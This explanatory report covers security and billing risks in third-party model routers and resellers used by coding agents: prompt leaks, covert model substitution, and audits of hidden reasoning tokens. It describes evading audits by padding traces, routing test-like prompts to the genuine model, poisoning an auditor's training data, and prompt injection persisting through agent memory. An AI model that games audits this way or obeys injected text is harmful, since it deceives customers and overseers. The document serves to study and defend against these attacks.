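| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a GitHub credential, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts to three models | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that handled requests from OpenRouter to one DeepSeek model, and obtained credentials from the affected machines | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
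| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |

A fourth host, Atlas Cloud, withdrew its models voluntarily while it completed security tests, after an incident involving a third party.

Deleting prompts sooner would have left less for the thief at Together AI to download, but it wouldn't have stopped someone from copying live requests on Phala's server. Novita's mistake lasted more than five months, and its customers would have had little reason to notice, because MiniMax's service presumably returned normal answers from the model they had requested.

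### What an unused canary shows

Moore's method can prove that someone read a prompt, but it can't prove that nobody did. Suppose a host lets someone copy a share c of its prompts, and the person who gets a planted secret uses it with probability u. If these events are independent for each prompt, the chance that the researcher sees nothing after n prompts is

P(no canary used) = (1 − cu)ⁿ.

If the host leaked every prompt but thieves tried only one key in 1,000, a test with 1,000 prompts would still produce no alerts about 37% of the time. Thieves probably test keys in batches, so the real result could easily be hundreds of alerts or none.

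Some readers of a prompt would never use a planted key. A thief looking for source code or customer records may have no interest in AWS, and a careful one may recognise the key as a trap. A company that secretly trained models on the prompts wouldn't need to open a link or try a password. Three is therefore the minimum number of breached hosts, and an operator can't assume a host is safe just because it produced no alerts.

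### What an agent sends to a fallback host

Moore's prompts contained only made-up secrets, but a coding agent's requests may contain real ones, even when the programmer never types them in. Security Arsenal, a security company, describes an experiment in which a decoy server posed as a model provider. The server received directory contents, file paths and the agent's list of tools, because agents normally send this material with their requests. The decoy routers described earlier also collected credentials from agent sessions.

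Because agents resend earlier material at every step, a password printed early in a session may reach many hosts. Suppose the router chooses a new host for each step and sends 2% of requests to a compromised one. The chance that the compromised host receives the password over the next 40 steps is about 55% (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Using one host for the whole session would reduce this chance to 2%.

Switching to a fallback host can expose the earlier part of a session, even if the operator chose the first host well. If the closed model in the coding-agent example fails at step 30, the outside host receives the first 29 steps too, including anything the operator was willing to share only with the original provider. The operator's agreement with that provider doesn't bind the new host.

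Moore advises operators to run models on their own machines where possible, and otherwise to deal directly with a major provider rather than use a router's default pool of hosts. Operators would lose some of the reliability that makes routers attractive. An operator who still wants a fallback could approve two or three hosts in advance and have the agent stop if none responds. For a coding agent, a short interruption is usually less harmful than sending a company's source code to an unknown host.

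Network Security Magazine also recommends removing anything that looks like a key from requests before they leave the operator's systems. This is worth doing, but a filter may miss a password in an unusual format, and it can't remove source code that the agent needs for its task. The magazine advises anyone who has sent secrets through third-party hosts since July to replace those secrets.

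## Paying for one model and getting another

A reseller can charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported that 11 of the 24 endpoints it examined at three unofficial resellers (45.83%) failed a test of model identity. The sample is small, and some of the failures pointed to a better model than the one on sale.

Tests can usually detect when a service replaces every answer with one from a very different model. They are much less reliable when the service replaces one answer in ten. This partial replacement harms agents more than chat users because agents make many calls per task.

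### The audit of shadow APIs

Zhang and colleagues call a service a shadow API if it sells access to well-known models where the models' developers don't offer it, uses its own credentials and doesn't publish where it sends requests. This definition excludes OpenRouter and routers that operators run themselves. They searched the code released with research papers and found 17 such services, which 187 papers had used.

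They then audited three popular ones, testing eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions that different models tend to answer differently, then finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. Three more matched the right model, but the match was unusually poor.

| Model on sale | Closest match | Endpoints |
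|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

The last four endpoints in the table matched a newer or larger model than the one requested. A reseller has no obvious reason to answer requests for GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, so some of these matches may be mistakes. But one reseller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could serve a newer model and still make money.

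The two GPT-5 endpoints probably weren't running GLM-4-9B, even though LLMmap matched them to it. They scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, and a model with 9 billion parameters is very unlikely to do that well. In LLMmap's measurements, their answers were also much further from GLM-4-9B than the official GPT-5's answers were from its own database entry. The endpoints probably differed in some way from ordinary GPT-5, but the test doesn't establish which model was behind them.

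Most of the failures probably weren't random errors. When the researchers tested LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time, which would produce less than one false alarm among 24 on average. A separate statistical test on the AIME answers flagged 11 endpoints, ten of which LLMmap had also flagged. But both tests could still flag an endpoint that serves the right model, for example because of an added system prompt.

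An endpoint can also pass the identity test and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own fingerprint at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have turned off the model's reasoning to save money. More expensive endpoints weren't measurably closer to the official ones.

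Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial routers, which they did not name. They trained classifiers on answers from the model developers' own services, using features such as whether the answer was correct and how many reasoning steps it contained. The GPT-5 classifier recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own service. It recognised at least 89% of answers from five of the nine routers that offered GPT-5, and between 13% and 71% from each of the other four.

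A low score isn't a direct measure of the share of requests sent to a different model, because a router could also lower the score by changing the prompt or the settings. Billing needs a separate check. One router charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied, even though the classifier recognised 90% of its answers as GPT-4o.

The study's response times look unreliable. At the official service and at each of the ten routers, the slowest answer to a maths question took between 45.5 and 45.8 times as long as the fastest. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce such similar ratios, which is a reason for some caution about the study's other results too.

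### Substituting only some requests

For a given prompt, a model gives each possible answer some probability. Call this distribution P for the named model and Q for the substitute. If a service substitutes a share ρ of requests, its answers follow the distribution

R = (1 − ρ)P + ρQ.

An honest service has ρ = 0. The auditor sees a sample of answers from R and has to decide whether ρ is greater than zero.

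The auditor will almost certainly receive some substituted answers. With ρ = 10%, the chance that 30 requests include at least one is 96%. But substituted answers are hard to recognise, because an answer from a good substitute could easily have come from the named model. When looking for routers that rewrite commands, by contrast, the auditor can usually recognise an altered command after receiving one.

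Rearranging the formula shows how partial substitution hides the difference:

R − P = ρ(Q − P).

When a service sends 10% of requests to a substitute model (ρ = 10%), its answers differ from the named model's by only a tenth as much as under full substitution. Some tests square this difference, which makes the substitution even harder to detect.

### Asking questions and running benchmarks

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models typically named only their family and developer, and answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. A host can also tell the model to give a false name, and a one-line system prompt saying the model was Llama usually worked.

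A classifier trained on each model's writing is harder to fool. Cai and colleagues cite earlier results of about 98% accuracy at telling different models apart and about 80% for larger and smaller models from the same series. But their own classifiers performed at about chance, with 48.7% to 51.7% accuracy, when distinguishing a model from a compressed copy of itself.

An auditor can also compare the resold model's benchmark scores with the official model's. This works best when the substitute is clearly weaker at the task. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini at one reseller. It scored 42.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 44.6% for GPT-4o-mini. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%, a difference of about three correct answers.

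Benchmarks are nearly useless for detecting that a provider has swapped in a compressed copy of a model. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA, another benchmark, the copy scored slightly higher than the original. An auditor who doesn't know the provider's randomness settings also can't tell whether a low score comes from those settings or from a different model.

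A dishonest host can defeat both approaches by sending anything that looks like a benchmark or an identity question to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. An auditor can make this harder by using varied prompts that resemble the agent's normal work.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test doesn't need recognisable questions. The auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The version that Cai and colleagues tested measures the similarity k(x, y) of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. It then computes

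D² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E means the average, x and x′ are answers from the service, and y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy. If the two sources are the same, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and D² is near zero. To see how large D² could be by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the two sets together, splits them at random and recalculates it.

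If a provider replaces only a fraction ρ of answers, D² is ρ² times its value under full substitution, so replacing 10% of answers leaves only 1% of the full signal. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies of those models. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest service.

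The test works better when a clearly different model fully replaces the original. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, it missed 18.7% of substituted endpoints and wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest ones. This result also depended on a fairly large sample of 600 requests per endpoint.

### Scoring each answer with the named model

If the named model is open-weight, the auditor can run it and calculate how likely it is to produce each returned answer. Some hosts also supply such probabilities, and Cai and colleagues consider comparing these with the probabilities from a trusted copy of the model to be the strongest software test. But four of the eleven providers they listed in March 2025 returned no probabilities, and a dishonest host could send genuine ones only when it suspected an audit.

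Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial substitution that needs only the returned text. The auditor sends a batch of ordinary prompts and gives each answer a score:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t (minus the logarithm of its probability under the named model), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of surprisal under the named model's distribution at that point. Answers from the named model usually score near zero. An answer from another model may contain tokens to which the named model assigns low probability, which raises the score.

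The auditor then allows for the host's settings by adjusting the calculation's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, until the batch's scores are centred on zero. This reduces the effect of any setting that applies to every answer, but an occasional answer from a substitute model still stands out. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and flags the service if there are too many.

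Mei and colleagues tested this on two open-weight models, using real answers from possible substitutes. The table shows how often the test detected a service that replaced 10% of answers when each audit used 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and longer ones at most 400.

| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
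| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test nearly always caught a model from another family, but it could miss the previous release of the same model. With longer answers, it detected Qwen3.6-27B in 69% of audits when an outside host ran the model and in none when the developer's own platform did. Increasing the audit to 400 requests didn't help with the developer's version, and even at ρ = 25% the test caught it only 7% of the time. How a host runs a substitute can therefore matter as much as which substitute it chooses.

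Two competing tests, including the two-sample test described above, detected nothing when the main substitutes replaced 10% of short answers. Mei and colleagues adapted the competing tests themselves, so this comparison may favour their own test. They also simulated the cheating services by mixing real answers from the substitutes with answers they generated from the named model. A real cheating service might use settings that make its answers easier or harder to identify.

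The test costs less than $0.16 in requests and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. It can't be used for closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, because outsiders don't have their weights. For these models, the auditor has to compare the reseller's answers with answers bought from the developer.

### How honest hosts differ

Honest hosts can also return different answers from the same open-weight model. Cai and colleagues ran two models themselves and sent 100 prompts to several services hosting the same models, with randomness turned off. No service's outputs exactly matched theirs. Small differences in hardware and software can change one token, which can then change the rest of the answer.

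Hosts also choose how far to compress the weights, how random the output should be, whether to discourage repetition and whether to add a system prompt. Mei and colleagues examined 37 endpoints for their two models on OpenRouter. Eight used weights compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, six ignored the customer's temperature setting, and two added their own system prompt. An operator whose router switches between these endpoints may notice a change in the agent's behaviour even though nobody has substituted the model.

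The auditor therefore has to compare the service with a set of honest distributions, one for each reasonable combination of settings. A test that allows only one combination will flag honest hosts. When Mei and colleagues did not allow for repetition penalties, their test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9% of audits with short answers. When they included the penalties, it flagged each of the 26 endpoints with ordinary settings at most 6.9% of the time, and most of them far less often.

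Allowing for more settings also makes cheating harder to detect. In theory, an honest batch of 200 should contain about 0.3 answers with a score above 3. Unusual but honest settings produce more, so the test had to allow five to eight such answers before flagging a service. Without the temperature adjustment, the threshold would have been so high that the test would have caught none of the main substitutes at 10% in three of the four combinations of model and answer length.

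It's not always clear what counts as substitution. Cai and colleagues include undisclosed compression, since the customer pays for the full model and gets a slightly different one. Mei and colleagues treat 8-bit weights as an ordinary choice by the host, but not 4-bit weights. Their test flagged the five 4-bit Gemma endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits with longer answers, but almost never flagged the three 4-bit Qwen endpoints.

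An added system prompt is another borderline case. One Qwen endpoint's documentation said that it added one, and the test flagged the endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. The endpoint may still have served the right weights, but an agent's operator might want to avoid it because the extra instructions could conflict with the agent's own.

### Why agents are more exposed

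A person who asks a chatbot one question has a 10% chance of getting the substitute if ρ = 10%. An agent may make 50 calls to finish a task. If the service decides independently for each call, the chance that at least one comes from the substitute is

1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵⁰ = 99.5%.

On average, the substitute handles five of the 50 steps. Nobody may read those steps, since a user typically looks at the finished work. One bad step can also spoil everything after it. Suppose the named model gets each step right 99% of the time, the substitute gets it right 95% of the time, and the agent can't recover from a mistake. The chance of getting all 50 steps right then falls from 61% to 49%.

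Prompt injection makes this worse. If the agent reads malicious text at step 20, it sends that text again with each of the remaining 30 calls. If only the substitute would obey the text, the agent is safe until the substitute handles one of those calls. With 10% substitution, the probability of that happening at least once is 96%, so the agent could be almost as easy to hijack as one that ran entirely on the weaker model. The damage can outlast the session if the substitute saves a planted note to the agent's memory.

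These figures assume that the calls are independent, which may be too pessimistic. Hosts save money by reusing their work on the earlier part of a conversation, and they lose this saving when they switch models, which is why Lin and colleagues treat a drop in reused tokens as a possible sign of switching. A cheating host may therefore prefer to use the substitute for whole sessions. Only 10% of sessions would then contain the substitute, but it would handle every step of those sessions.

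Lin and colleagues also ran 25-turn conversations, which are closer to an agent's session than single questions. They gave the model an identity and a user preference, later changed the preference, and then checked whether it remembered both. The official GPT-4o passed all 15 checks over five conversations. It passed only six through one router, and the field that identifies the system behind each answer took four values instead of one. The router may have switched models or cut earlier messages. Either would be dangerous for a coding agent whose early instructions told it not to touch the production database.

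Statistical tests can't protect an agent during the session in which the substitution happens. An audit of 200 requests is as long as four 50-call sessions, and over that many calls an agent would already have acted on about 20 substituted answers. The tests are more useful for deciding whether to keep using a service.

### Substitution that the developer announces

Some developers openly substitute one model for another. Anthropic runs automated safety checks on every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Requests about offensive cybersecurity are supposed to fall back visibly to an Opus model. So are a large share of requests about biology with both helpful and harmful uses. Anthropic warns users who do cybersecurity work to expect this often.

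Fable 5.2 still sends some cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that Anthropic's first tests found about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1. But an independent evaluator saw a switch after asking for a plan to make an application more secure. A coding agent that fixes security flaws could easily send similar requests.

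Text that the user didn't write can cause the switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks on Opus 5 and 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, cites a report that tool names and words in the system prompt can also trigger the checks on Fable 5. An outside attacker could therefore use a file to trigger the switch, but this would help them only if the older model were easier to hijack.

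In the formula, ρ now depends on the prompt. It may be close to zero for ordinary programming and close to one for a security task, so an average over all requests is a poor estimate for either. The 50-call calculation doesn't apply, because flagged text that stays in the conversation may trigger the checks at every later step. An auditor is likely to miss the older model by testing only ordinary prompts, and could mistake an announced fallback for fraud by testing only security prompts.

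Operators who call Fable 5 from their own programs have to plan for blocked requests. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes two ways to fall back to Opus 4.8, one on Anthropic's servers and one in the operator's own code. Hyrax warns that retries and the calls that follow a tool result are often built separately and can omit the fallback settings. An agent might then handle a block correctly on its first call but fail to do so on a later one.

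Hyrax also says that the main model-name field doesn't show which model handled each turn, and recommends logging a more detailed usage field. A harness that logs only the main field could attribute an entire session to Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 handled some of the turns. A dishonest router could falsify both fields.

### Changes under the same name

When a developer updates a model under the same name, P itself changes. Comparing a reseller with the developer's current service won't reveal this, because both may have moved to the new version. Cai and colleagues cite a 2023 study that tracked changes in ChatGPT's capabilities over time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the official services they used as a reference may also have changed without notice.

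An operator can detect such a change by saving the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts when they first test the agent, sending the same prompts later with the same settings, and running a two-sample test on the two sets of answers. If the test finds a difference, the operator knows to repeat the agent's security tests. A difference doesn't mean that anyone cheated, because the developer may have improved the model or the host may have changed its hardware.

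A reseller may change its supplier or shut down, so one check at the start isn't enough. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found had closed by the time they wrote up the audit. The researchers recommend repeating a few fingerprint questions every day or every few thousand requests, and keeping the raw answers. An agent that makes 50 calls per task would complete dozens of tasks in a few thousand requests, so an operator doing sensitive work may want to check more often.

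## Checking reasoning that the provider hides

A provider can run the model it promised and still overcharge, because much of the bill may be for reasoning the customer never sees. Researchers have proposed ways to check these charges while keeping the reasoning secret. Their methods can catch crude cheating, but a provider that prepares for the audit can evade them. They are even less useful to an operator who wants to know why an agent took an action, because they check only how much reasoning there was and whether it was on topic.

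### What the customer receives instead

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. OpenAI has charged customers for traces they can't see since it released its o1 models in September 2024. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* reported that these hidden "reasoning tokens" were billed as output. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, which covers models as recent as GPT-5.5, says they are still hidden and billed this way.

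*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for hiding the reasoning trace. The trace is long and messy, with dead ends that would confuse many users. Showing it could help competitors copy the model and help attackers get round its safeguards. Hiding it also lets the provider change models, prompts or tools without changing what customers' software receives.

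The customer usually gets the answer, a short summary of the reasoning and a token count. Some developers also return the reasoning trace in encrypted form, which the customer can't read. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows the usage record for a maths problem sent to OpenAI's o4-mini. It lists 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 (89%) were hidden reasoning. Sun and colleagues measured an even higher share across four OpenAI models, with between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every token of the answer.

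### Two ways to inflate the bill

A dishonest provider can report more reasoning tokens than the model produced, which Sun and colleagues call naive inflation. In adaptive inflation, the provider also adds filler to the trace, such as repeated steps or text from other requests. This takes a little more work, but it gives the provider a padded trace to show an auditor.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the possible cost with a test of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. One run used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772, and more than 60% of that was for hidden reasoning. If the provider misreported the hidden tokens by 30%, the customer would lose more than $12,000:

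$66,772 × 0.60 × 0.30 ≈ $12,019.

The $66,772 is an estimate that ARC Prize calculated from the price of another model, o1-pro, before o3 had a public price. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists it as a "retail cost". The listed cost was $6,677 in December 2024, when Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* described the same run. ARC Prize later adopted a price of $80 per million tokens, which would make the run about $8,880 and the overcharge about $1,600. At any of these prices, the overcharge is 18% of the original bill.

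Agents give a provider more opportunities to overcharge, because each step can have its own hidden reasoning. An operator's harness can at least count the calls it makes to a model. If the operator instead rents a complete agent, the provider may also hide the calls between its internal agents and the tools they use. Sun and colleagues warn that the provider could then make needless calls or bill for calls that never happened.

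### How CoIn checks a hidden trace

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that samples the hidden trace without revealing all of it. The provider splits the trace into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens, then uses a model chosen by the auditor to compute an embedding for each token and each block. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents meaning, so texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings. A token's embedding and its block's embedding together form the token's fingerprint.

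Next, the provider hashes each fingerprint, which turns it into a short code that would change if the fingerprint changed. It then builds a Merkle tree by joining the codes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating this until one code, the root, is left. The provider sends the root to the auditor, and from then on it can't change, add or remove a fingerprint without changing the root.

When a customer questions a bill, the audit first samples a random 30% of the blocks and 10% of the tokens in each. The provider returns the fingerprints of those tokens, along with the other codes needed to recompute the root. For a trace of 4,096 tokens, it returns 12 of these other codes per sampled token. If the recomputed root matches the original, the token was in the trace that the provider committed to.

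Checking fingerprints at random positions also tests the billed token count. Suppose a provider bills for 4,000 tokens but committed to only 3,000. It has no valid fingerprint for a quarter of the positions, so a check of ten random positions would miss the gap only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). To pass reliably, the provider has to fill the missing positions.

CoIn looks for filler with two small neural networks, f and g, each of which gives a score between 0 and 1:

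S₁ = f(average embedding of the sampled tokens, embedding of their block)

S₂ = g(embedding of the block, embedding of the answer)

The first score is low if the tokens don't seem to belong in their block, and the second is low if the block seems unrelated to the answer. CoIn then reaches a verdict either by comparing the average scores with a threshold or by feeding them to a third small network. If the verdict is unfavourable, the customer picks another block to test. The audit ends at the first favourable verdict, so the auditor flags the provider only after running out of blocks. The customer may then ask to see the original reasoning.

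Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on traces from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is visible, and added the filler themselves. With three fabricated tokens for every genuine one, CoIn caught an average of 94.7% of padded traces using the third network, and this is the figure often quoted. A provider that padded traces this much would charge four times the correct amount for reasoning. When 10% of the tokens were fabricated, the detection rate was 40.1%.

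A customer could make up for this by auditing several responses. If each audit independently had a 40.1% chance of catching the provider, five audits would catch it at least once about 92% of the time. This only helps if CoIn rarely flags honest providers. On honest traces, the two relevance networks were right 82.9% and 87.9% of the time. The full audit should flag fewer honest providers than either network alone because it gives the provider several chances to pass, but those chances also make it easier for a dishonest provider to pass.

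Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because real reasoning includes digressions. When Sun and colleagues showed a language model the text of genuine blocks that the second network had wrongly rejected, the model also judged 36.7% of them irrelevant to the answer.

The audit also needs the provider's cooperation, and a provider may have honest reasons to refuse. With 256-token blocks, an average audit of an honest trace exposed the embeddings of 38% of the blocks. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the reasoning from such material, they recovered much of the general meaning but little of the wording. Revealing that much could still be unacceptable to a provider that hides its reasoning from competitors.

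### Estimating the length from the question and answer

Wang and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on CoIn, criticised it for requiring so much cooperation and for missing repeated passages. Their own method, PALACE, estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and answer alone. A classifier first decides whether the question is about maths, coding, medicine or something else. A small language model trained on that subject then reads the question, the answer and their lengths, and predicts the number of hidden tokens. During training, the model receives a reward that depends on its relative error:

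reward = max(0, 1 − |predicted − actual| / actual).

The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true length. The table gives results for a version with 3 billion parameters and for a simpler method that uses only the lengths of the question and answer.

| Subject | PALACE correct | Simpler method correct | PALACE's average error | PALACE's error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
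| General | 87.3% | 67.9% | 17.8% | 6.3% |
| Maths | 62.4% | 27.1% | 30.6% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 59.9% | 45.0% | 34.8% | 5.6% |
| Medicine | 59.1% | 45.0% | 34.1% | 13.6% |

PALACE is therefore a poor way to check a single response. About four in ten of its coding estimates are off by more than a third, even when the provider reports honestly, and the 30% misreporting in the $66,772 example would fall within the 33% margin. Totals are more useful because estimates that are too high partly cancel out those that are too low. The coding total was off by only 5.6%, so a provider that added 30% to every response would probably be noticeable over many responses.

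These results depend on having good training data. Wang and colleagues assume that the provider will release a set of questions, full reasoning traces and answers, and that someone can verify that the provider's own models produced them. A provider that hides its reasoning would have to reveal some of it, and would probably have to do so again after each major update. The tests also used standalone questions with visible traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained to imitate it. In an agent's steps, the prompt may instead contain a whole session and the answer may be one short tool call, and PALACE's accuracy on such steps is unknown.

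### Checking a stand-in for the computation

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these methods share a basic weakness. The auditor wants to know how many tokens the model generated, but checks something that usually goes along with that number. CoIn checks whether the trace looks relevant, and PALACE checks whether the count fits the answer. A false report can pass either check, a problem the paper calls the proxy gap.

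The provider also supplies the evidence. It can run the auditor's test privately, try different versions of the trace and submit one that passes. CoIn's Merkle tree doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the provider from changing a trace it has already chosen. Hoque and colleagues call this a trust paradox, since the auditor has to trust the material that the provider has most reason to falsify.

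They tested this argument on CoIn, PALACE and a statistical method from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025). The table shows the largest average overstatement they report for each.

| Method | What the provider supplies | Overstatement that passed |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | The trace | 1,469% |
| PALACE | The answer and the training data | 247% |
| Statistical method | The token counts | 50.85% |

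The simulated provider overstated the count by 1,469%, which would turn an honest reasoning bill of $100 into $1,569. It did this by repeating the genuine trace many times, exploiting the weakness that Wang and colleagues had pointed out. If exact copies were rejected, the provider could still overstate the count by 687% by changing each copy slightly. In another test, cheap fake reasoning written by a small model overstated the count by 770%.

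These percentages may not apply to longer traces. Hoque and colleagues used traces of two to seven blocks, and the shorter ones generally allowed larger overstatements. They also set the threshold for CoIn's simpler verdict at 0.5, while Sun and colleagues used 0.6. This probably made little difference, because the other verdict, from the third network, was mainly what limited the attack.

The PALACE result is less damaging than it looks, because the researchers reached 247% by corrupting 5.2% of the training data. This planted a backdoor in PALACE itself, much as an attacker might poison an agent's training. Wang and colleagues could fairly object that they had assumed verified data. But the provider could also raise PALACE's estimate by 30% on average without violating that assumption, by rewriting its answers to be longer, and the customer would pay for the extra length as well.

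The statistical method is for cases where the customer can read the whole trace. The provider can still overcharge because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. The auditor estimates how many tokens each response should have, subtracts this from the reported number to get Z, and keeps a running score:

M = (1 + λ₁Z₁)(1 + λ₂Z₂) … (1 + λₜZₜ),

where each λ controls how much one response counts. The auditor flags the provider if M goes above 20, a threshold meant to limit the chance of flagging an honest provider to 5%. Hoque and colleagues overstated every tenth response by 10,000 tokens and understated each of the others by 41. Over 1,000 responses, the total rose by 50.85% and M never crossed the threshold.

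The running score does have a flaw, but a customer who can read the trace should often be able to reject this scheme's inflated token counts by comparing them with the length of the text. The figures imply that an honest response averaged about 1,900 tokens, or very roughly 7,600 characters of English. A token of ordinary English text covers at least one character, so the provider could not split such a response into 11,900 tokens.

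Neither the CoIn nor the PALACE researchers appear to have published a reply. Hoque and colleagues say that breaking three methods doesn't prove a robust one is impossible. They also tested partial fixes. When the auditor chose CoIn's relevance networks only after the provider had committed to a trace, the share of fake blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. A check for near-copies caught 95% of blocks with one changed token but only 56% of those with ten, and it wrongly flagged 7.4% of honest traces.

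To close the gap completely, the auditor would need evidence that the provider can't fake, such as a cryptographic proof or an attestation from protected hardware. The evidence has to cover the computation that generated the tokens, because the provider could feed filler to a trusted device that only counted them. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes reducing the overhead by having the provider prove its computation for only a small random sample of requests.

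A router can also falsify the bill even when every count is correct. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng et al., 2026) describes a router that submits one genuine receipt twice and leaves out another. Each receipt is valid and the total adds up, but the customer pays twice for one call and not at all for the other. The router gains if the repeated call was more expensive. In the paper's system, TokenProv, both parties to each handover sign a record of it. The auditor then checks that every call the provider accepted has exactly one receipt.

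### Real tokens the customer didn't need

A bill can be too high even if the model generated every token. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that secretly make a model write more, for example by adding an instruction to its system prompt. On four open-weight models, five such methods made visible answers at least ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points. The largest increase was 720-fold. Since the researchers limited answers to 4,096 tokens, that model's normal answers must have averaged fewer than six tokens. A provider would have much less room to inflate the long answers typical of coding agents.

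Chen and colleagues detect hidden instructions that lengthen answers by sending each question twice, once as normal and once with a request for a longer answer. If a hidden instruction has already lengthened the first answer, the second will usually be only slightly longer. With 20 questions per audit, the method had an average detection rate of 85.1% and a false-alarm rate below 2%. It flagged 7 of 15 live services. This doesn't show that all seven meant to overcharge, because a provider might add such an instruction to improve its answers.

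A provider could lengthen hidden reasoning in the same way, and CoIn would probably accept the trace because it would be genuine and relevant. PALACE might detect the increase if it were large enough. Hoque and colleagues exclude this case from their study because they regard it as a question of efficiency rather than honest billing.

An operator can limit the loss without an audit by capping output tokens per request. At $40 per million tokens, which Sun and colleagues list as o3's price in 2025, a cap of 10,000 tokens limits the output charge to $0.40 per request. If the cap is too low, the model may use all its tokens on reasoning before it reaches an answer.

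### What a passed audit means for security

Suppose the coding agent's main model returns a command to install a package, along with a two-line summary and a bill for 2,600 hidden tokens. CoIn and PALACE both find nothing wrong. The operator has some evidence that a trace of plausible length and topic existed, but the audits don't show that the named model wrote it or that it led to the command.

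Several of the attacks described earlier could therefore go unnoticed. If a router changes the package name after the model has answered, the trace is still genuine and the altered command is still about installing a package, so CoIn's relevance score would probably change little. If a malicious web page caused the model to install the package, the trace may be about that installation and score well. A cheaper substitute model could also pass if its reasoning is about as long as the named model's. The researchers designed their methods to check bills rather than detect attacks, and none of them tested these cases.

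Seeing the full trace would help with some of these attacks, since a person might notice the model following instructions from a web page. But even a complete and genuine trace may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what determined the model's output. The harness therefore still has to check the package name and the command before running it, even if the reasoning passes an audit.

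## What a visible reasoning trace shows about an external model

Suppose the coding agent submits a command to install a package, and the reason given in its reasoning trace is that the package will resolve a version conflict. An operator who approves the command for that reason assumes that the named model wrote the text, that nothing important is missing from it, that nobody altered it in transit, and that the version conflict is really why the model chose the package.

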